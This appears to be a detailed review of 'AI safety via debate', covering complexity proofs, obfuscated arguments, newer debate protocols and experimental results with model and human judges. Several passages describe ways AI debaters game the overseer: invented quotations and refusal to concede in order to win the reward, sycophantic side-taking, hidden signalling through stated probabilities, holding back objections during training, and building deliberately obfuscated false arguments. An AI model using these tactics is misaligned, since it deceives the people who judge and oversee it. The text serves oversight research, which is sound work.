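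Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second count, since only 11 and 13 are prime. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again disputes the second count. She claims one in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15, and Bob disputes the one in 14 and 15. She now has to say that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that her counts add up and that 15 is 3 times 5. With 2<sup>100</sup> numbers in place of 16, the debate would need 100 rounds.

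The same halving works for any program that stays within the memory limit. Write *R*(*a*, *b*, *t*) for the claim that a program whose memory now contains *a* will contain *b* after *t* steps. Then

$$R(a,b,2t)\iff \exists m\;\;\forall (u,v)\in\{(a,m),(m,b)\}\;:\;R(u,v,t).$$

Alice states the memory contents *m* at the halfway point, and Bob picks the half that he disputes. If her claim was false, at least one half must be false too, so Bob can always pick a false one. If it was true, she can give the true midpoint and both halves will be true. After enough rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check. A program with *s* bits of memory can go through at most 2<sup>*s*</sup> different states before it repeats one, so about *s* rounds are enough. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could find the winner by going through every possible debate in turn,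 keeping only the current one in memory.

The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and follows a procedure chosen to suit the problem, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The halving argument also requires a deterministic process. In a simulation with random events, a dishonest debater could choose outcomes that are each plausible but very unlikely to occur together. Irving and colleagues describe the results as analogies and do not expect real machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

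Lechner and colleagues question how relevant the analogy is. They argue that future AI systems will probably surpass people by learning facts about the world that people haven't learned, rather than by solving the hardest cases of such problems. The debaters would then have to learn what is true partly from the judge's verdicts, so the judge's mistakes could lead them to make many more errors. In their model, even cooperating debaters can make a number of errors proportional to *k* × *d*, where *k* is the number of wrong verdicts and *d* is the number of errors they would make with a perfect judge. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown an answer after each guess, its error rate gradually falls to about the rate of errors in those answers, but with debate it may never get that low.

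The proof also shows that debate's power comes from the skill of the debaters. HCH can rely on having many members, but a debate has only two, so they must already be able to find the best arguments. Debate lets a weak judge use what skilled debaters know, but it does not give debaters skill they lack.

### Handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold useful debates, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network that saw only those few pixels. The researchers had trained the judge beforehand to recognise digits from random non-black pixels. After the debaters had finished, the judge decided which of the two digits fitted better.

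| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Four | 48.2% | 85.2% |

The researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked, so the honest debater's task was harder than a choice between two digits suggests. OpenAI's shorter announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives an intuitive explanation: an image is likely to contain more convincing evidence for what it shows than for something else. In its example, the liar reveals a curve at the bottom of a 5 to make it look like a 6, and the honest debater responds with pixels at the top right, where a 6 usually has none.

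Requiring the liar to name a digit in advance helped the honest debater by leaving it less to refute. When any wrong guess by the judge counted instead as a win for the liar, the honest debater won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

As a proof of concept, the experiment supports the claim that honesty has an advantage when debaters can't fake the evidence, but debaters who use words can invent it. The debaters here also didn't learn to debate, because a search program chose their pixels by trying many sequences on the judge. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether training would lead a model to honesty. Nor does it test whether a model would choose to be honest, since the researchers assigned one side to tell the truth.

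### Debaters that imitate and debaters trained to win

An imitation model trained by self-play to win debates is no longer an imitation model, because the training rewards whatever persuades the judge, including things no human debater would say. Developers who train debaters this way give up the safety case for imitators and rely instead on the opposing debater to make bad conduct a losing strategy.

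In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that the reward can strongly shape a model's behaviour. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions before a weaker judge model. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, but they were still rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Late in training, they rarely conceded and behaved just like critics told to attack. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution.

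The same pressure can also correct bad behaviour. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give wrong answers, but these solvers learned to solve the problems correctly anyway, probably because a correct solution was easier to defend. In both cases the reward overrode the developers' instructions. Whether this helps or harms depends on whether a model has an easier way to win than telling the truth.

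Developers could instead train the debaters only to imitate records of people debating. This training doesn't reward a model for finding tricks that work on the judge, and people should already know how to assess the kinds of arguments it makes. But a pure imitator is usually no more capable than the people it imitates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls this the basic problem with pure imitation, and in a debate it limits safety as well as capability. If human debaters usually miss a certain kind of flaw, their imitators will miss it too, and the judge will accept false answers that contain it.

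The records also have to show the behaviour the model should learn. In the original game, both agents choose their answers, so both can be honest. Many experiments instead assign one side the wrong answer to test whether the judge can spot it. A model that faithfully copies the debaters on that side learns to argue for falsehoods as well as a person can.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compares a debater trained by imitation with a version of it trained to win. The debates were about short stories that the judge could see only through quotations. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to copy debates by people and by GPT-4. They then had it write two alternative speeches at each turn and trained it to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in its side.

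In a tournament between versions from different stages of this training, the imitator won 31% of its debates and the final version won 67%. The final version won 82.5% of the debates between the two. The judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate when both debaters were the final version than when both were imitators. The final version quoted almost twice as many words from the stories, so some of its extra persuasiveness came from giving the judge more evidence. A small model may be a poor copy of the debaters it learned from, so the comparison doesn't show how much reward training would add to a perfect imitation of a skilled debater.

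Developers can also prompt an existing assistant to take a side without training it to debate, which avoids teaching it to exploit a particular judge. But existing assistants have already had training that rewards pleasing people, and this can affect how they debate. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave four assistants moral and other contested questions, along with descriptions of judges who would probably disagree with them. The assistants tended to choose the side the judge would favour over the one they had consistently supported beforehand. They were more persuasive when they defended the view they had held, which gives some support to the idea that lying is harder. But these questions had no agreed answers, so the study could not show whether the correct side won.

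Prompting also can't supply ability that the model lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that an untrained critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

One intermediate option is for developers to sample ten speeches from an imitator and use the one that a model of the judge rates highest. Each speech is still something a person might have said, so this leaves less room for strange tactics than long training does. But the selection favours persuasive speeches whether or not they are honest, and the more speeches developers sample, the more the result resembles a debater trained to win.

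## When nobody can find the flaw in a false argument

The case for debate assumes that an honest debater can point to the flaw in a false argument. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this often fails when people debate. A dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side knew how to find. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument, and they had no fix for it.

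### Debates about physics

The researchers had people play the part of the models. As Barnes explained on AXRP, the debaters knew a lot of physics and argued about physics problems in front of online workers who knew little about the subject. To qualify as a judge, a worker had to score five out of five on a critical reasoning test and miss at least one question on an easy physics quiz.

At first, dishonest debaters won with simpler tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters dodged questions, so the researchers had both sides list explicit claims and then debate one disputed claim. Some overstated their confidence. If a liar gives 99.99% for something whose real chance is 98%, the liar's figure looks better than the honest one 98 times in 100, so the researchers scored the accuracy of the probabilities instead of counting wins. Others changed what they meant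 by a word halfway through, so the researchers let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. With a model, the opponent could question a saved copy instead.

None of these changes prevented obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build one for every physics problem they were studying, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes also noted that models might be better than people at using such arguments.

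### Knowing that a conclusion is false

Someone can be sure that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that such a number is not prime without finding its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob runs the test, so he knows that at least one of her statements is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he had a factor. In the proof that debate reaches PSPACE, Bob can always pick the false half, but only because the proof assumes he has unlimited computing power.

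Barnes and Christiano think a judge would probably see through this particular argument, because proving that the test works is plainly easier than searching for factors. The judge had no such clue in the physics debates. Experts often can't turn their experience into steps that a layperson can check, so the honest argument became long too. In one physics debate, it had reached about 30 statements with less than half of it written out. At the bottom of the argument, the two debaters' probabilities differed by at most 4 percentage points, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater.

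Building an obfuscated argument takes little skill. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, because either A is false, or A is true and doesn't imply F. She can then split each claim in the same way, using new statements. Each round doubles the number of claims and still leaves exactly one false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and to find the false one, Bob would need to know whether seven particular statements are true.

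### A hundred steps and one flaw

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and its conclusion holds only if every step does. The judge has to tell whether the argument is sound or contains a single false step whose location neither debater knows.

| What the judge sees | Sound argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| The side defending it | Each step is almost certainly right | Each step is almost certainly right |
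| The side attacking it | Some step is wrong, but there is no telling which | Some step is wrong, but there is no telling which |
| One step, picked at random | Always sound | Sound 99% of the time |
| Fifty steps, picked at random | All sound | All sound half the time |

A judge who thinks the two cases equally likely, and then finds one random step sound, should raise their estimate of the chance that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.3%. Finding 50 sound steps raises it to 67%, and finding 90 raises it to 91%. By then the judge has read almost the whole argument, so the debate has saved very little work.

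The judge's own mistakes make this worse. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that each extra check guards against false claims but also gives the judge another chance to reject a true one. The judge must check 95 steps to have a 95% chance of including the flawed one. Over that many checks, a judge who wrongly rejects one sound step in a hundred would reject a sound argument about 62% of the time.

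Bob can truthfully say that each of the 100 steps has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the judge cannot work out from this how likely the conclusion is. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all the steps are right is 37%. If exactly one step is wrong, that probability is zero. If the steps all depend on the same measurement, so that they are either all right or all wrong, it is 99%. Bob's figure for each step is the same in all three cases, and a dishonest debater can also quote it when attacking a sound argument.

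A reader of the original post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument looks obfuscated. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step, but worried that the reasons for suspicion would be hard to defend. For example, a physicist may feel from experience that one approach to a problem will get messy, but the judge cannot check that feeling.

Trees of agents have a similar problem. A copy may split a question into subquestions that no copy can answer reliably. Barnes argued that outsiders can't always distinguish such a tree from a good one without going through all of it.

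### Writing out every step

Another reader suggested that both debaters first write out their whole argument in language the judge can follow, so that each can search the other's for an unsupported claim. Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves theorems about a similar arrangement.

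In the simplest version of doubly efficient debate, Alice writes out all *T* steps of a computation, some of which are human judgments. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater can always win with work proportional to about *T* log *T*, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a constant number of human judgments, however long the computation is. The method is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

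These rules exclude Alice's argument about RSA-2048. No person could judge "there is no factor below X" as a single step, so she would have to write out the divisions, and there are far too many. In the 100-step example, Bob can go through the steps and find the false one if each is small enough for him to predict what a person would say about it.

People often disagree, so a second version has Alice state the probability that a person would answer yes at each step. Suppose she is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one study out and says three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them find that flaw.

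This version also assumes that small changes in the raters' opinions cannot add up to a large change in the answer. If every probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K*δ, for some constant *K*. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. The number of human judgments grows with *K*² but not with *T*. Even when *K* is 1, though, the published rules require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step.

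Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately and that these judgments are correct. The requirement to write everything out may be harder to meet. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's own reasoning can be short while the version a person could judge is too long to produce. If a model reasons in a thousand steps and each takes a million steps to explain, Alice has to write out a billion steps. Splitting the argument and following only one branch would avoid this, but a flaw could then stay hidden again.

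### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to splitting claims, but Bob no longer has to find the false part. He only estimates how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes, and a random draw with that probability comes out as yes or no. Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
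2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. If Bob's new probabilities imply a different figure for the claim from the one he gave before, Alice gains on average if she named the direction of the change correctly and loses if she got it wrong.
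5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues on it from step 2.
6. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The possible rewards grow from level to level, so the human verdict counts the most.

Alice now defends the false 100-step argument. She divides it into ten blocks of ten steps, and neither debater knows where the flaw is.

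| Claim under debate | Bob's estimate | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps are sound | 0%, because he knows the conclusion is false | 0 |
| One of the ten blocks is sound | 90%, because exactly one block is bad and he can't tell which | 0 |
| One step in the block that Alice picks is sound | 99%, because the block has a 10% chance of containing the flaw | 0 |

Bob's estimates agree with one another at every level, so Alice gains nothing by calling them too high or too low. When a person judges the last step, Alice can say that 99% was too low. She gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to pick a block and a step at random, and Alice would have won 99% of the time.

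If Alice secretly knew where the flaw was, she could always pick a sound step and collect the 0.01. The proof shows that Bob can counter any such strategy by playing repeatedly against copies of Alice and adjusting his probabilities, until her ability to tell them from the truth is as small as he likes. His work grows with 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is about a billion for ten subclaims but about 10<sup>90</sup> for a hundred, so Alice has to split the argument in two stages.

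### The price of stability

An honest Alice can lose under these rules. Suppose all 100 steps are sound, but Bob still claims that exactly one is wrong and gives the same estimates as before. Every step Alice picks turns out to be sound, but she gains only 0.01 each time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee her a win only if her argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim, taken by itself, has at most a probability ε of differing from what she says. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε. If an argument has ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, because one false step at a random place always overturns the conclusion, though each step has only a 10% chance of being the false one. If the conclusion depends on what most studies find, and two-thirds of them support a drug, ρ is only 4, because overturning that majority takes errors in a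 quarter of the supporting studies.

With *d* levels of splitting, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it scores on average at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}.$$

Whatever Alice does, there is a Bob who can hold her average score over many questions to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice answers correctly}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta,$$

where η is a margin that he can shrink by doing more work. To score as well as an honest prover, Alice therefore has to answer nearly every question correctly.

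In the 100-step example, *d* is 2. If developers set ρ to 4, Alice needs about 0.016, so her 0.01 is too little and the protocol rejects a sound argument. If they set ρ to 10, she needs only 0.001 and passes. But Bob then has to keep η well below 0.001, and because his work grows with 1/η², the method takes at least as much work as checking all 100 steps. The protocol prevents the obfuscated argument from winning, but it can't accept an equally fragile honest argument with less work than checking every step. Alice would need a different argument for her conclusion, such as one based on many independent pieces of evidence, most but not all of which have to hold.

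A July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The original definition of stability used the probability that one subclaim is true given the others, while the new definition considers each subclaim by itself. Even the corrected guarantee applies only on average over many questions. It also assumes that Alice commits to a strategy first and that Bob then finds a good response to it.

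### Letting the opponent reject fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on it. After *d* levels, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

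Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical method and that the method is justified if most papers support it. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking a false one at random. If she says that only 50 papers support the method, a single false claim could reverse the majority. Bob can reject that argument as too sensitive without reading any papers.

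If the human judge never errs, an honest Alice with a stable argument always wins. If her answer is wrong, she loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, so repeating the debate makes it very likely that she loses at least once. With 99 subclaims per split, three levels and ρ = 4, about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching a false answer, even though the full tree has 970,299 statements at the bottom. If the judge erred 1% of the time, an honest Alice would lose 1% of her debates and a dishonest one at least 2.5%, so developers would have to compare loss rates instead of rejecting her after one loss.

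The guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it holds for each question, not just on average. Honest play is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. Bob can follow the same procedure against every Alice, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

The protocol does little for the 100-step argument. With two levels of ten, ρ is 10, so each debate has a 1% chance of reaching the flaw, the same as checking a random step. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask for human judgments and can't examine how people arrive at them. Barnes and Christiano had already suggested in 2020 that debate might only be able to verify arguments that are small, or robust enough that a false conclusion would need many flaws.

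Some robust arguments may not need a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) construct protocols in which a verifier checks a single prover. One of their cases requires that the result of the computation stay the same even if a small share of the human judgments are wrong.

### True evidence that misleads

Even when the verdict is correct, Alice can choose which true statements to make in reaching it. In the caffeine review, she could reach the right answer but begin with the most striking studies, so that the reader overestimates how much caffeine helps. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that a debater can use this freedom to pursue another aim and still win. Barnes and Christiano had already seen true claims that together suggested something false, so they let debaters argue about which answer the claims supported.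 That protects the answer under debate, but the judge can still draw wrong conclusions about something else.

Holland and colleagues mathematically analyze a narrower danger, in which Alice uses the debate to pass on hidden information. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge tolerates small errors in the probabilities Alice states, so she can make them all slightly too high to signal one thing and slightly too low to signal another. Each signal is faint, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the opponent look for small errors that persist over many rounds. This limits how much Alice can signal but gives the judge more work. Their result measures what the record of the debate reveals, so it doesn't show how often a human judge would be misled.

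### Certifying an answer and learning to give it

The protocols so far assume that the debaters play well, and address what a judge can then certify. But training may not find the honest side's winning strategy, and it failed to do so in the examples constructed by Lechner and colleagues.

In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters know a set of standards that the judge might be using, but not which one the judge is using. The paper defines a quantity, the debate learning dimension, that gives the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee if they don't choose at random and the judge never errs. Li and colleagues' protocol avoids part of the learning problem because Bob only carries out a fixed calculation, but Alice still has to learn what is true.

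### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched one based on debate. It depends on debaters not holding back during training, which none of the theorems can guarantee. Training reinforces what a model tries, so it won't reinforce a kind of objection that the model never raises. If a debater would make a winning objection only once in a million debates, there is about a 1% chance that it will appear in 10,000 training debates. Developers who never see the objection might conclude that the flaw was too hard to find.

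Prover-estimator debate offers a partial check, because developers can compare Alice's average score with the score an honest prover should reach. A low score means training has failed or the problem has no stable argument the model can give. A high score is reassuring only if Bob was trying to lower it. When both debaters are copies of one model, a tendency to hold back could affect both.

A safety case also has to cover the system's use after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest continuing to run doubly-efficient debates without human judges, and trusting Alice's answer unless Bob objects. Bob then has to keep catching errors on questions unlike those in training, with no person checking him. Barnes did not expect strong assurance from any set of debate rules. She thought people would more likely conclude that nobody could do better, rather than that the system deserved trust.

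Finally, the system's users have to be able to tolerate some wrong answers. Under its assumptions, the theorem for prover-estimator debate guarantees that Alice is right on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions. If ε is 0.001, she could still be wrong on almost 5,000 questions in a million, and those could be the ones where a mistake does the most harm.

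## What experiments with debate have found

Researchers have tested whether an imperfect judge is right more often after hearing two imperfect debaters argue than without the argument. This is a more modest question than the one addressed by the theorems about debate. Published results range from large gains in accuracy to large losses, and much of the variation comes from what the researchers compared debate with.

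### The standard design and its baselines

The judge in these experiments has to know less than the debaters, while the researchers have to know the right answer to score the verdict. Researchers put the judge at a disadvantage either by hiding a text that the debaters can read or by choosing a less skilled judge, such as a smaller model. They usually assign each debater one of two possible answers to a question, let the debaters speak for a few turns, and record which answer the judge picks.

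In the simplest baseline, the judge answers alone. The more common baseline is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. Researchers usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, but in *open* consultancy the adviser defends whichever answer it believes is correct. Some studies add a baseline in which the judge sees a proposed answer with no argument for it.

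The choice between these can decide the result. Let *w* be the share of questions on which the adviser defends the right answer. Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts right advice, and *b* the chance that the judge accepts wrong advice. The judge's accuracy is then

$$w\,a+(1-w)(1-b).$$

A trusting judge might accept right advice 95% of the time and wrong advice 75% of the time. In assigned consultancy, where the adviser is wrong half the time, this judge would be correct 60% of the time. In open consultancy, where the adviser picks its own answer, the judge would be correct 81% of the time if the adviser were right 80% of the time. A debate that left the judge at 70% would therefore beat assigned consultancy by 10 points and lose to open consultancy by 11.

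The assigned consultancy baseline shows what happens when the adviser may be working against the judge. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc note that many of the errors in consultancies with human judges arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. The open consultancy baseline is closer to asking an ordinary assistant, which normally tries to be right.

### Debates about hidden texts

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues ran two studies in 2022, one with single-turn debates and one with two-turn debates, in which people judged arguments written by other people. Neither study found a significant increase in the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) had debaters quote from a text that the judge could not see, and debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters were skilled people. Debate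 did not help when GPT-4 was the debater, according to a 2026 paper on debate training by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues.

Language models soon did better. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made debaters more persuasive, partly by sampling several speeches and keeping the one a judge model preferred. They then tested the debaters on people and on judge models that had played no part in the selection.

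| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without expert knowledge | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate added 28 points to the scores of both model and human judges, but their scores differed much more under consultancy. When advisers are wrong half the time, the formula above becomes ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2, so the judge models' score of 54% means that they accepted right advice only 8 percentage points more often than wrong advice. For people, the difference was 56 points. The models were much better at comparing two arguments than at judging one by itself.

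Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. The proposal depends on this trend, because debaters will presumably become more persuasive as models improve. The 4-point gain that Arnesen and colleagues got from training a model to win fits this pattern. Julian Michael, who worked on that study, said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that an earlier judge model had agreed about 90% of the time with whichever AI was arguing, so the team trained a better-calibrated one. With the new judge, debate was the only method they tried in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

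Hiding the text from the judge gives debate an extra advantage, because the debaters supply evidence as well as argue about it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images, where weaker models judged stronger ones. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task. But where the judge could see everything relevant, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

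### Code and puzzles with nothing hidden

Researchers at New York University tried to create a large skill gap between AI debaters and human judges. They asked people with no programming experience which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, while models argued for each. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, they dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions. Models trained to be truthful are poorly suited to testing whether judges can resist dishonest arguments.

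Later experiments avoided this by letting the debaters choose their own answers. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported such debates, with GPT-5-nano judging GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3-8B. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. In some debates both debaters proposed solutions, and in others one proposed and the other criticised. The judge could find both sides right or both wrong.

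Debate did worse than open consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and won one. Showing the judge only the proposed solutions, without speeches, worked at least as well as either method in nearly every case. The judge gained from seeing a stronger model's answer but not from the speeches about it.

Debate did worst on programming problems with two proposers from the GPT-5 family. The judge approved 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no speeches, 39% after two consultants defended their solutions, and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's accuracy was 62% under consultancy and 11% under debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident models answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right. Debate changed 21% of the judge's verdicts compared with its verdicts without speeches, and 76% of those changes were for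 the worse. Even if all the other changes were improvements, the net loss was about 11 percentage points.

Picking the best of four speeches helped debate on the puzzles. With GPT-5-mini as the only proposer, debate's score rose from 72.6% to 80.1% while consultancy's fell from 78.0% to 75.0%, giving debate its only win over consultancy.

Three months later, the same researchers and Naman Goyal published a more favourable result in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used only the format with one proposer and one critic, in which the critic could agree or disagree with the proposer's solution. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzle set. They tested five pairs of models.

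They scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for "incorrect" verdicts combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of incorrect solutions that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "correct" verdicts. If 80% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of only 44 out of 100.

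| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved by the judge alone | Debate's gain over open consultancy (95% interval) | Judge checked the solution itself: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100%, 100% |
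| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67%, 53% |

The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The critic in those pairs was also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Because both problems occurred in the same pairs, the experiment can't show which mattered more, and five pairs is a small sample for a general rule. Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone was not enough to produce a gain.

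Where debate helped, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The drop in wrong approvals matters for training because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in these pairs.

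After hearing the critic, the successful judges scored within 3 points of the critic itself, so a developer who fully trusted the critic could have skipped the judge. A judge is needed because the critic might be dishonest, but these critics weren't trained to win, so the experiment hardly tested that danger. The experiment also gave the proposers no practice in building obfuscated arguments.

### How far the baseline moves

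The first pair in the table shows how much the results depend on the comparison. Elasky and colleagues kept the solutions and speeches fixed and changed only the judge or its instructions. The original instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. The simpler instructions omitted both requirements.

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain, in points |
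|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 2 |

The score under debate barely changes from top to bottom, while the score under consultancy rises by almost 13 points. About half of the original 14-point gain disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller judge better instructions. They treat 7 points as the more reliable estimate for this pair.

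Extra computation doesn't explain the gain on code. Adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points.

The February and May results conflict less than they appear to. Qwen3-4B was a judge in both studies and gained nothing from debate in either. The pairs that benefited in May used much stronger models, and the May study didn't use the format with two proposers, which had caused most of the harm in February. In a later summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal add mathematics to the tasks and say that debate helps once the judge is above some threshold of capability. This fits both sets of results, but they identified the threshold after seeing which pairs improved.

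### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested judges who already had an opinion. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to believe that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when in fact there was an established market to regulate.

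The researchers collected 507 judgments from people recruited online, across five conditions. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). With consultancy, where the adviser was assigned either answer, accuracy stayed about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When the final question was about a related subject the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase could be due to chance.

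The human result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The reported percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy. With groups of that size, a 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The main evidence for debate is that accuracy improved within the debate group, which had started below 50%. Some of that improvement may be unlucky first guesses evening out when people answered again.

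Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined people's verdicts after the debates in a vote that gave more weight to confident ones. In a pool of individual verdicts, 61.3% were right. Those given with at least 85% confidence were right 75.0% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the pool.

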